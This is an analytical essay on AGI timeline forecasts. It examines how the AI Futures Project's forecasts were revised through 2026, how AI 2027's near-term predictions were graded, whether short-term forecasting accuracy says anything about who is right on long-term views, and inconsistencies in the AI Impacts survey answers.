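| Mid-2024 | 2035 | Partly time spent with people who had shorter timelines |
| December 2024 | 2032 | An early timelines model; high scores on RE-Bench, a test of AI research engineering |
| April 2025 | 2031 | Two versions of the model behind *AI 2027* |
| July 2025 | 2033 | Corrections to that model; evidence that AI tools slowed programmers down |
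| November 2025 | 2035 | Early results from a new model |
| January 2026 | January 2035 | Adjustments to the new model's output |

The early entries are rough. Lifland inferred 2070 as a plausible median for Kokotajlo from his Metaculus forecast, which gave a 30% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2040. Two years later, Kokotajlo raised that probability to 40%, which moved the inferred median twenty years earlier.

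The next drop, from 2050 to 2030, reflects both a change of mind and a change of milestone. The "point of no return" is the time after which people can no longer alter how things turn out, and it could come well before TED-AI. Lifland's record is even easier to misread. In 2020 he gave a median of 2041 for Metaculus's question about "weakly general AI". Treating that figure as his first AGI forecast would make it look as if he pushed AGI back by nineteen years in 2021. Lifland doesn't know what he would have said about AGI in 2020, but thinks it would probably have been later than 2041.

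### Old modes and new medians

In January 2026 several newspapers reported that the AI Futures Project had pushed back its forecast. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* reported that the group had thought AI was most likely to automate coding in 2027, with superintelligence following later that year. It gave 2034 as the new date for superintelligence. The two dates suggest a delay of seven years, although the article reports a delay of about three.

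Unlike 2034, the 2027 date was a mode. *Introducing AI 2027*, published alongside the scenario in April 2025, reports that Kokotajlo's median had already moved from 2027 to 2028 while the group was writing *AI 2027*. The group kept the story in 2027 because that was still his most likely year, and "because it would be annoying to change". Other members had medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s. In November 2025, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) added a note to *AI 2027* to explain this.

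The 2034 figure came from the group's new model, run with Lifland's settings, which were then the default on its website. The newspapers were therefore comparing different statistics from different forecasters, but they were right that the dates had slipped by years. If mid-year is used where only a year is on record, Kokotajlo's AGI median slipped by about two and a half years between April 2025 and January 2026, and Lifland's by three and a half.

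The website's date came from setting every parameter to its median, which need not give the median date. Suppose a milestone needs two independent advances, each with a median of 2030. A single run with both at their medians puts the milestone in 2030, but the chance that both have arrived by then is only 25%, so the true median is later. The AI Futures Project concedes that it had not displayed its old medians or its new mode very prominently, which made the mistake easy.

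### Three updates in 2026

Since January 2026 the group has published separate forecasts for AC and for the *Superhuman AI Researcher* (SAR), the point at which a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. A colleague, Brendan Halstead, joined the other two in August.

| Milestone | Forecast made | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Halstead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
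| AC | January 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | |
| AC | April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | |
| AC | 16 August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | January 2029 |
| SAR | 16 August 2026 | End of 2028 | About 2030 | |
| SAR | 10 November 2026 | 2027 | 2027 | 2027 |

In January, Kokotajlo's forecast for TED-AI was December 2030, and in August his forecast for AC was November 2027. Plotting those dates as one series would show a drop of three years, but they are for different milestones. His AC forecast moved by about two years.

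AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) attributes the April revision mainly to new data and a lower requirement for AC. METR had revised its measurements, and new models such as Claude Opus 4.6 had kept to the fast trend that began in 2024. Kokotajlo therefore cut his estimate of the task horizon's current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% task horizon he thought AC needed from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him so much.

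A rough calculation can separate the effects of the faster doubling time and the lower requirement. In January, Kokotajlo's median for AC was about 47 months away. If the task horizon grows exponentially, a doubling time of 4 months instead of 5.5 shortens the wait in proportion, to 34 months. Dividing the requirement by three saves log₂ 3, or about 1.6, doublings. At 4 months each, that takes off another six months and leaves 28, which points to about May 2028, close to the published forecast of mid-2028. The lower requirement therefore explains a third of the revision, or nearly half if it is applied before the faster doubling time. The split is approximate because the group's model isn't a plain exponential, but a substantial part of the revision came from lowering the requirement rather than from faster progress. Nobody can check whether one year is the right requirement until AC arrives.

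The April post also reports that the TED-AI medians moved about a year and a half sooner.

The August revision was smaller: seven or eight months for Kokotajlo and about six for Lifland. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added two ways to estimate the date of AC, by extrapolating either coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers, or the leading AI company's revenue. One of the group had named both kinds of evidence months earlier, in the discussion under *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), as things that might improve on METR's trend, which makes it less likely that the new methods were chosen to get a preferred answer.

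All three methods gave Kokotajlo similar dates, which made him slightly more confident. That agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because members of the AI Futures Project may, by their own account, have unconsciously picked inputs that confirmed their existing views. The project also says that Lifland looked at results from a simplified uplift model before he set his own inputs.

The August update also changed what the group was forecasting. Its members had never agreed on whether their dates allowed for a deliberate slowdown, and they now decided to assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. For any member who had been allowing for a slowdown, the new assumption should lead to earlier dates even without new evidence about AI.

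Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, then inferred from METR's assessment of Anthropic that AI was speeding up the company's progress by a factor of 1.7. All of them now expect SAR in 2027 without a substantial deliberate slowdown, and they put the chance of TED-AI before 2028 at between 35% and 65%. SAR requires AI that can do the coding, so Lifland's AC median must now be at least two years earlier than his previous median of January 2030.

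### Do the revisions look rational?

The few forecasts on record show that Kokotajlo and Lifland both raised their probability of AGI by a fixed date. Kokotajlo's probability of AGI by 2040 was 30% in 2018 and 40% in early 2020. He later gave probabilities by US presidential term that put 76% (28 + 35 + 13) before January 2037, which implies at least 76% by 2040. Lifland's probability of AGI by 2036 was a little over 10% in 2021 and about 20% in July 2022. By January 2026, his median was January 2035, which implies more than 50% by 2036.

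These movements are unremarkable. If the forecast moved from 30% to 40% and then straight to 76%, the squared revisions add up to 0.14, less than the 0.21 that a forecaster starting at 30% should expect overall. Kokotajlo probably went higher than 76% while his median was 2027. If he reached 90% and came back, the total is 0.28, still far below the 2.48 that would be suspicious at the 5% level.

A related rule limits how often a probability can climb. If a rational forecaster starts at p, the chance that she ever reaches a higher value q is at most p/q, because otherwise those cases alone would pull her average later forecast above p. Lifland's climb from 10% to 50% had at most about a one in five chance, and Kokotajlo's from 30% to 76% at most about two in five. So the shift in their medians from the 2060s and 2070s to the 2030s is something a sensible forecaster might go through once. The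 two are colleagues who watched the same events, so their records are closer to one test than to two.

Less reassuringly, most revisions went in the same direction as the one before. Counting the move of April 2026, Kokotajlo's AGI median changed nine times, and six of the eight changes after the first repeated the previous direction. For Lifland, five of seven did. Forecasters who absorb news too slowly produce streaks like these, as Nordhaus found in economics. Time passing without AGI can also produce streaks by pushing the median later, but it can't explain the long runs of revisions to earlier dates, or most of the move to later dates in 2025. Lifland's own account suggests that he learned slowly. In 2021 he was discounting people with short timelines as a self-selected group, and he then spent four years moving towards their view.

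Still, these lists include only the forecasts that somebody wrote down, and medians can mislead even when the record is complete. In August 2026, Lifland's 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles for AC were June 2027, January 2030 and October 2070. Suppose his probability was spread evenly between those points. Evidence that raised his probability of AC by January 2030 by ten percentage points would move his median about eight months earlier, while evidence that lowered it by ten points would move his median ten years later. His actual distribution surely thins out more gradually after 2030, so the delay would be shorter than ten years, but it would still be longer than eight months. Kokotajlo's 90th percentile was April 2030, so the same evidence would move his median by only months in either direction. When one forecaster's median slips much further than another's, their beliefs may have changed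 by the same amount.

### Was the reversal noise or news?

The reversal between 2025 and 2026 could mean that Kokotajlo and Lifland were overreacting, or simply following the mood.

Much of Lifland's lengthening came from changes to his models. He moved from 2031 to 2033 partly because of errors in the old model, and to 2035 because of a new one. Correcting an error is a good reason to revise a forecast, but it isn't evidence of how fast AI is moving, and within a year the new model turned out to have a large error in the other direction. In August, Lifland and Halstead both set their AC forecasts later than the model's output, partly to allow for unknown mistakes. Lifland was glad he had made the same adjustment to the *AI 2027* model. But unknown mistakes can also make a forecast too late, and in November this one seemed too late.

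The reasons given in 2026 for revising timelines are mostly observations, and other forecasters reacted to them too. In January, Cotra's median forecast for the best task horizon at the end of 2026 was 24 hours, with an 80th percentile of about 40 hours. By early March, she considered her software engineering forecasts much too conservative. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026) describes the same pattern among AI experts generally, whose timelines lengthened in 2025 and then shortened.

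That makes private noise an unlikely explanation. Shared noise is harder to rule out, because the forecasters listen to each other. Greenblatt's analysis influenced Kokotajlo in August 2025. A year later, Kokotajlo lengthened his estimate of the doubling time for coding uplift, partly in deference to Greenblatt and Lifland. When these forecasters all revise in the same direction, their agreement is weaker evidence than the same number of independent opinions would be. On balance, the 2026 revisions look like responses to news, while much of Lifland's 2025 lengthening seems to have come from problems with his models.

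### Was the November surprise foreseeable?

Lifland and colleagues call the acceleration at Anthropic very unexpected. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive of the three, gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress at least 1.7-fold in November. They considered several explanations for the miss, including wrong parameters and a wrong model structure, but reached no firm conclusion.

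A large revision after such a surprise can be rational. In August, Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance of SAR by the end of 2028. Suppose there was a 4% chance of news that would make SAR by then practically certain. For the average to stay at 50%, his probability without that news has to fall to (50 − 4) / 96, or 47.9%. He should then expect to lower his forecast by about two points 96% of the time and raise it by about fifty points the other 4%. Much of the November revision follows from the August model. When the group kept only the simulated histories that matched the 1.7 figure, the median date for SAR was February 2027. However, those histories come from the part of the model that the group had thought least likely, so there is little reason to trust it there. The group's simpler extrapolations gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028.

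Zvi objects that the information wasn't new. He points out that six weeks before METR's report, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 had estimated a speedup of at least 1.5 times, and that staff at the AI companies had begun warning of rapid progress even earlier. He thinks anyone who made a major update in November had been making a mistake before then, and that many of these revisions should have come months earlier.

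His argument is strong for September and October but weaker for August, because the system card appeared after the August update. A forecaster who had given 4% to a factor of 1.7 should have raised that probability sharply on seeing an official estimate of 1.5. If nobody in the group did so, an outsider who had read the system card could have predicted the direction of the next revision, which shouldn't be possible with an efficient forecast. But the group may well have changed its mind in September and not published until November. A company's estimate of its own progress also deserves less weight than an outside assessment, though METR's depended partly on Anthropic's cooperation. The AI Futures Project was not alone in expecting a smaller speedup, since Greenblatt, who follows the subject closely, had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 times during 2026.

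Zvi argues in *AI #194* that some of the updating came late and some of it went too far. He puts the probability of SAR in 2027 at a little below 50%, and would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to it had appeared by the end of 2028.

Later evidence gives some support to his caution. Mother Jones reported later in November that OpenAI, using a measure similar to METR's, found only a small increase in its own models' rate of progress. Naam thinks the data from inside OpenAI and Google should push forecasters towards later dates. The AI Futures Project named METR's report as the biggest single source for its revision, and that report covers one company. If OpenAI's figures are representative, the next revision should partly reverse this one.

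### A public log of forecasts

After the April update, one reader complained that quarterly posts were too slow and explained too little. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview five days after the post appeared. The reader attributed about half of the 18-month revision to Kokotajlo's lower requirement for AC, which the post justified in a few words about how impressive Opus 4.6 was.

The reader proposed that forecasters keep version logs like those programmers use for code. Each forecaster would keep a file with a full probability distribution for an agreed milestone, and would record a date and a reason for every change. Anyone could then compare two versions or two forecasters. A member of the AI Futures Project replied that the group could easily start posting small changes whenever it liked, but was wary of committing to something that might become a chore.

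Keeping a log takes effort, and it may collect a lot of noise if forecasters make a small change after every model release. But unlike quarterly posts, a log would show whether a forecaster changed her mind gradually or ignored the evidence until November. It would also provide many more revisions to test, all for the same milestone.

The group's website already keeps dated copies of its members' distributions, including those of January and August 2026. To make the record testable, each forecaster would mainly need to add the probability of AC, SAR and TED-AI by a few fixed dates, the condition the forecast assumes, and a line separating revisions due to new data from those due to changes in the model or the requirement.

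## Does accuracy about next year show who is right about the next decade?

Several people have scored forecasts about 2025 and 2026, but nobody can yet score Kokotajlo's and Lifland's dates for the automation of AI research. The existing scores can help show whose forecasts for the 2030s are better only if people who disagree about the 2030s also disagreed about 2025, and often they didn't.

### *AI 2027* after one year

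In AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo checked 15 numerical predictions from their scenario. For each one, they estimated how fast the world was moving compared with the scenario, where 1 means on schedule and 0.5 means half as fast. Their overall estimate was about 0.65.

That figure depends on how the grades are averaged. Seven of the 15 predictions concern computing power, which Lifland and Kokotajlo consider less informative than what AI can do with it. They therefore averaged within each subject first and then across subjects, which gave 0.58 to 0.66. Without that step, the 15 grades have a mean of 0.75 and a median of 0.84.

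The choice of pace matters more for events further in the future. The scenario was published in April 2025. An event it places six months after publication would arrive after nine months at a pace of 0.65 and after seven at 0.84. The scenario reaches superintelligence at the end of 2027, 32 months after publication. That becomes mid-2029 at 0.65 and mid-2028 at 0.84. Both dates assume that the pace stays the same. Lifland and Kokotajlo expect compute and staff to grow more slowly, which moves the mid-2029 date to mid-2030.

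The individual grades varied a lot. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, the scenario predicted that the best score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. It rose to 74.5%, less than a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. AI was speeding up research less than predicted, mainly because the forecast started from too high an estimate of the speedup in early 2025, which Lifland and Kokotajlo have since lowered.

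By August 2026 the group estimated that AI progress was moving at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. A pace below 100% doesn't show that its members expected too much progress, because the scenario followed Kokotajlo's most likely year, not his median.

### Benchmarks, revenue and the people asked

The AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, asked a larger group to predict AI progress in 2025. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, 421 people took part, mostly recruited through X and a newsletter. Half expected that by 2030 machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

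| Question, for the end of 2025 | Value given to forecasters | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research engineering) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55%, later 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2%, later 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

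These are good forecasts, except for revenue. Participants could also give ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. Depending on the benchmark, 70% to 87% of the ranges contained the answer, but only 58% of the revenue ranges did.

The revenue error had two sources, an outdated starting value and underestimated growth. Epoch AI puts revenue at the end of 2024 at about $6.4 billion, not $4.7 billion. If forecasters started from the lower figure, the median forecast implied that revenue would grow 3.4-fold, but it grew 4.8-fold. Each source accounts for about half the error on a logarithmic scale. One participant reports the same pattern on the blog Planned Obsolescence, where they write that their own forecasts were somewhat too high for benchmarks and much too low for revenue.

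A different panel was much less accurate about benchmarks. The Forecasting Research Institute runs the LEAP panel of AI experts, superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments) and members of the public. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected the best AI score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed.

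The LEAP and AI Digest panels both forecast AI's score on FrontierMath. Benjamin Todd, who joined LEAP in August 2025, forecast 32% for the end of 2026 and says that most of the panel expected less. Months earlier, AI Digest's forecasters had correctly predicted 40% for the end of 2025. AI therefore beat the expectations of most of the LEAP panel but matched those of AI Digest's forecasters.

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, and AI experts had done better but still underestimated it. Most forecasters expected an 80% task horizon of three hours at the end of 2026, but AI reached that in April. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of the year, but the two companies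 had passed $100 billion by July. Todd thinks his own early forecasts were too slow because he couldn't tell whether the faster trend since 2024 would last, so he aimed halfway between the old rate and the new one.

Todd thinks company leaders were the main group to expect too much, "and only a little". He adds that readers would have done well to assume that whatever the leaders promised in six months would take six to 18 months. That could mean waiting three times as long as promised, which is more than "a little". A delay of that proportion adds one year to a six-month promise, but ten years to a five-year promise.

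Todd's scoring also has a bias he doesn't mention, because when he wrote in October 2026, forecasts for the end of the year could already have proved too low but not yet too high. This doesn't explain the FrontierMath result, where the best score was already 94% in September, but it weakens his claim that "almost everyone" was too slow. Forecasters also weren't too slow about everything, since Todd and most others correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now.

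### A review that found the opposite

Every year the LessWrong user jessicata collects predictions about AI and grades those whose dates have passed. In her review of predictions about 2025, eight of the eleven she graded were overestimates. These included Elon Musk's claim that AI would probably be smarter than any single human, and a forecast of a 75% score on the benchmark Humanity's Last Exam, where the best actual score was 37.2%.

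She points out a selection effect herself. People who make striking near-term predictions tend to be those who expect something striking to happen. A panel gets an answer from every member, including those who expect an uneventful year and would never have posted about it.

Her predictions also differ in kind, because many name a threshold, such as AGI or the replacement of half of all white-collar jobs, and a threshold prediction is false if the event comes late. In 2024 Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's "o-series" models would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, during 2025, but none did. In December of that year, more than a thousand AI researchers answered a survey that asked when AI would solve an unsolved problem of this kind, and their median answer was about 2054. OpenAI claimed such a solution in September 2026, although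 mathematicians may need years to validate it. If it holds up, McLau named the wrong model and a date nine months too early, while the researchers' median was 28 years too late. A reader who checked at the end of 2025 would have marked only McLau wrong.

Whether a forecast looks accurate also depends on the measure and the period used to judge it. In March 2025 Amodei said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. jessicata graded this false "in the relevant sense", because she doesn't think the number of lines is a meaningful measure. One commenter thought lines of code were a natural reading of the remark, though he still considered the prediction probably wrong. jessicata's review stops at the end of 2025, while most of Todd's big surprises came in 2026.

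So the scorers don't really contradict each other. Progress in 2025 was slower than *AI 2027* and the boldest posts on X predicted, roughly in line with the AI Digest's median forecast, and much faster than the LEAP panel predicted.

### When both camps expected the same thing

Suppose a reader is undecided between two camps. The fast camp gives AC a 90% chance of arriving by 2035, and the slow camp gives it 10%. She trusts them equally, so her own forecast is 50%. When a near-term result comes in, she should update according to Bayes' rule:

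new odds on the fast camp = old odds × P(result if the fast camp is right) / P(result if the slow camp is right)

The table shows what she should believe after a result to which the fast camp gave a 60% chance.

| Chance given by slow camp | Her weight on fast camp | Her forecast of AC by 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 52% | 52% |
| 30% | 67% | 63% |
| 6% | 91% | 83% |

In the top row, the result hardly changes her mind, however impressive it is. If both camps had given it a 95% chance, both would receive excellent scores, but the result wouldn't change her mind at all. How much she can learn about the next decade from the result depends on how differently the camps forecast it, and their accuracy alone doesn't show that.

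The AI Digest's survey comes close to the top row. People who expected human-level machines by 2030 scored an average of −0.014 on the benchmark questions, compared with +0.059 for people who expected them later. Individual scores ranged from about −6 to 2, and higher was better. A difference this small could easily be due to chance (p = 0.39). The people with short timelines had tended to predict somewhat higher benchmark results, but the two groups' predictions were too similar for one year of results to show which group was more accurate.

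Epoch AI explains why even several years of evidence might not show which forecast is right. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize, has argued for timelines of several decades. He and Lifland disagree less about how fast benchmark scores will rise than about how much high scores reveal about AI's ability to replace human workers. Another saturated benchmark would fit both views. Evidence about real work, such as Naam's figures from inside AI companies, would do more to show which view is right.

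Disagreements about risk are even harder to settle with short-term results. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 22 people who disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The worried group gave it a 20% chance and the sceptics 0.12%. They looked for the questions resolving by 2030 that would most change their minds. The best one they found was whether evaluators would discover highly dangerous abilities in an AI model. When each sceptic was paired with a worried participant, their forecasts differed by 22.7 percentage points on average, and the answer to that question would have narrowed the gap by only 1.2 points.

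A sceptic's odds have to rise about 208-fold to go from 0.12% to 20%. By Bayes' rule, that takes nearly eight independent pieces of news, if each is twice as likely on the worried view as on the sceptical one. Faster AI progress might not count as such news, since someone can expect AC in 2028 and still think it will be safe.

### The tournament of 2022

The best direct test of whether short-term accuracy shows who is right about the long term is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. In 2022, 169 superforecasters and domain experts in the tournament answered questions about AI, climate, nuclear weapons and pandemics. By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to what AI later achieved.

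| AI result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts gave each of the four results 2.2 to 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters did. If the results were independent, multiplying these ratios would favour the experts by 65 to 1. But all four results came from the same advances in language models, so they count for little more than one or two. They are still evidence that the experts had a more accurate view of AI progress.

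It is weaker evidence about their judgement in general. Climate experts also expected more from technology than superforecasters did, and they were further off. Their median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 a kilogram, and the superforecasters' was $4.50. The actual cost was $7.50. If experts usually expect rapid progress in their own field, they will seem to have good judgement whenever progress there is rapid.

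Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. The correlations between each person's accuracy and their estimates of risk by 2100 were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The most accurate quarter of participants was not clearly more or less worried than the least accurate quarter.

The test was too weak to show that near-term skill is unrelated to judgement about 2100. Most of the 38 questions weren't about AI. Many were about unlikely events or slow-moving quantities, which is partly why individual participants failed to beat a rule that always predicts no change. Such a rule can do well over two years and still be useless for forecasting the rest of the century.

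The questions also didn't separate the camps well. In an earlier post written with the institute, Morris notes that experts and superforecasters agreed on many short-run questions but disagreed strongly about the existential risks those questions were supposed to predict. After months of argument, they still disagreed about the risks.

The next large batch of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts 9%. A "yes" would raise the odds on the experts' view ninefold, while a "no" would lower them by only 8%, because both groups expected it. So the outcome both groups consider most likely would leave the argument almost where it was in 2022.

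### Does skill last at longer distances?

Some evidence suggests that good short-range forecasters remain good at longer ranges. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* describes a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, which found that superforecasters looking 300 days ahead could distinguish events that would happen from those that wouldn't as reliably as ordinary forecasters looking 60 days ahead.

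However, three hundred days is much shorter than ten years, and that result doesn't show that the advantage keeps growing over longer periods. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters underestimated how far AI would advance within three years, despite their general skill. Skill at weighing news and past frequencies may be less useful when a technology is doing something it hasn't done before.

Scores on large collections of resolved questions, such as those on Metaculus, can mislead about forecasting skill over several years, because the questions people ask about the near and distant future aren't equally hard. Suppose a forecaster gives a 3% chance to each of a hundred unlikely events over the next five years, and three of them happen. Her average Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.029. On close elections one month away, she might score 0.24. She would seem about eight times better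 at five years than at one month, because it is easier to score well on unlikely events than on close elections.

A fair comparison would track forecasts on the same questions from five years before they resolve to the last month, and include every question written at the start, not just those that resolved early. Few forecasting sites have existed long enough to have many complete records like this.

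### AI systems as forecasters

The same gap in the evidence affects AI systems, a new group of forecasters. On 5 September 2026 an AI system won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and others came second and fifth. These systems use large language models to search for news, divide a question into parts and combine several estimates.

Two months earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* had reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on the institute's benchmark. The best came from the company Cassi AI. Failing to find a difference doesn't prove there is none. The institute also warned that it had last collected superforecasts in 2024 and used a statistical adjustment to compare people and AI systems that had answered different questions.

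Good Judgment, a company that sells forecasts by superforecasters, objected strongly in *Not So Fast* that the comparison uses people working largely alone with little chance to update. That isn't quite fair. *ForecastBench* (2024) reports that the 39 superforecasters had nine days, and about halfway through they could see one another's reasoning and discuss each question. The company makes a better point in *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026), which notes that AI developers now know the type and source of many questions and can prepare for them.

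Another problem is that the systems see market prices. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) examined 527 forecasters on ForecastBench and, after allowing for the number of tests, found none that clearly beat the price it was given for market questions. The two that came closest were a Cassi system and the superforecasters' median. Staying close to a well-informed price is a sensible way to forecast next month, but a system asked about AI in 2040 will rarely have such a price to start from.

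Metaculus provides a more recent comparison because its professional forecasters compete with the bots every season. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the best bot team's average score against the professionals, where zero would be a tie.

| Season | Bot team's score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
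| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer difference is tiny (p = 0.935), although four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot. Together with ForecastBench, this is good evidence that the best AI systems are roughly as accurate as top human forecasters on questions that resolve within weeks or months.

No one knows how well AI systems forecast five years ahead. A system can appear on ForecastBench's main leaderboard 50 days after its developers submit it, and Metaculus's seasonal questions are short by design. Developers can also test a system on past events by giving it only the information available at an earlier date. That works well for short questions, but a five-year test needs a language model trained on nothing from the last five years. Today's models were trained on text about those years, and a model from 2021 would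 be a much weaker forecaster. Asking current systems for dated probabilities about 2030 and 2035 would at least start a record, though developers will have replaced them all long before anyone can score the forecasts.

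## Do near-term and long-term answers agree with each other?

Long before we can score a forecast about 2040, we can check whether it is consistent with the same person's forecast about 2027. If the two contradict each other, at least one is wrong.

### Three rules

Probabilities for AI milestones have to obey at least three rules:

- The chance that something has happened can't fall as the deadline moves later. A forecaster breaks this rule if she gives AC a 25% chance by the end of 2030 and then, when someone asks in which year the chance will reach 20%, names 2032.
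- A milestone that includes an easier one can't be more likely than the easier one by the same date. SAR requires AI that can do the coding, so a 30% chance of SAR by the end of 2028 contradicts a 20% chance of AC.
- Conditional answers must average to the unconditional one. If a forecaster gives AC a 60% chance of arriving by 2030 without a deliberate slowdown and a 20% chance with one, an overall answer of 65% is wrong however likely a slowdown is, because it is higher than both conditional answers.

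Few people would break these rules if they saw the two answers side by side. The contradictions are easier to miss in surveys, where the questions describe the same future in several different ways.

### The AI Impacts surveys

The research group AI Impacts has surveyed authors at leading AI conferences since 2016. One question is about "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), which exists when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Another is about "full automation of labour", when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers.

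*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the answers of 738 researchers in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023. AI Impacts collected the answers for the latest edition, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, in December 2024 and published them in September 2026, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The table shows the year in which the combined forecast reaches 50%.

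| Survey | HLMI | Full automation of labour | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

(Portfolio gives 2059 for HLMI in 2022.)

Between 2022 and 2023, the forecast date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier and the date for full automation moved 48 years earlier. The dates for 32 narrower tasks, such as folding laundry or assembling LEGO, moved only one year earlier on average. Respondents seem to have changed their minds about the distant future but hardly at all about the near future.

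But the changes are similar in proportion to the waiting time. The wait for HLMI fell from 38 years to 24, and the wait for full automation from 142 years to 93, both a drop of a little over a third. At the same rate, a task that was six years away in 2022 would be about four years away in 2023, which is one year earlier on the calendar. A single belief that everything will take about a third less time could therefore produce all three revisions. That belief can't explain every answer, though, because 11 of the 32 tasks moved later.

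The comparison with 2016 is harder to explain, because the forecast dates for 15 of the 18 tasks in that year's survey have since moved later, while the date for HLMI has moved earlier. These shifts are consistent only if respondents now expect a much shorter gap between those tasks and HLMI than in 2016.

None of these dates represents the whole field. For the latest edition of its survey, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses, and about 10% replied. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, since those companies now publish less at the conferences where AI Impacts finds its respondents. The answers also predate developments in 2025 and 2026.

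### One event, two answers

AI Impacts asks about each date in two ways. Half the respondents receive a list of probabilities and name the year in which the milestone will reach each one. The other half receive a list of years and give the probability for each. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, published the raw answers from 2023. These are the medians for HLMI:

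| Form of the question | Median answers |
|---|---|
| In how many years will the chance be 10%, 50%, 90%? | 5, 20, 50 years |
| What is the chance within 10, 20, 40 years? | 10%, 30%, 50% |

One group's answers imply a 50% chance of HLMI within 20 years, while the other's imply a 30% chance by then and don't reach 50% until 40 years. Grace and colleagues, who fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers before averaging, found nearly the same ratio, with a 50% chance at 17 years in one group and 34 in the other. The groups also differed on when machines could replace shop assistants. One gave a median chance of 50% by 2043, while about 85% of the other group thought the chance would reach 50% in 2043 or sooner.

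Each respondent saw only one form of the question, so none of them contradicted themselves. But AI Impacts assigned the forms at random, so the two groups should have had nearly the same beliefs on average. Many respondents would presumably have given a different date if they had received the other form. The definition of HLMI was the same in both forms, so different milestones can't explain the gap. I'd still call it incoherence, because many respondents probably had no settled distribution over dates and made one up in response to the question. Someone who sees 10, 20 and 40 years may assume that these are sensible periods to consider and spread the probability across them.

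The published median of 2047 combines answers to the two forms of the question, which are 17 years apart. In the next edition, the median moved by only five years, to 2042. That move can still reflect a real change of opinion if AI Impacts kept the mix the same, but the date itself depends heavily on how the survey asked the question.

### Every task and every job

The gap between HLMI and full automation is much larger. An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task better and more cheaply should be able to do every occupation too. Full automation should therefore be at least as likely as HLMI by any date, according to the second rule. Yet the median survey answer for the chance within 20 years was 30% for HLMI and 2% for full automation.

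Grace and colleagues don't know why, but they point out that the questions differed in more than the milestone. Only the HLMI question included the assumption that science continues "without major negative disruption". That assumption could make HLMI look more likely, but not by nearly enough to explain the gap. If HLMI has a 30% chance without a disruption, and the chance of no disruption is d, then full automation must have a chance of at least 30% × d. For that chance to be as low as 2%, d can't exceed 7%, so respondents would have to be at least 93% sure of a major disruption to science within 20 years.

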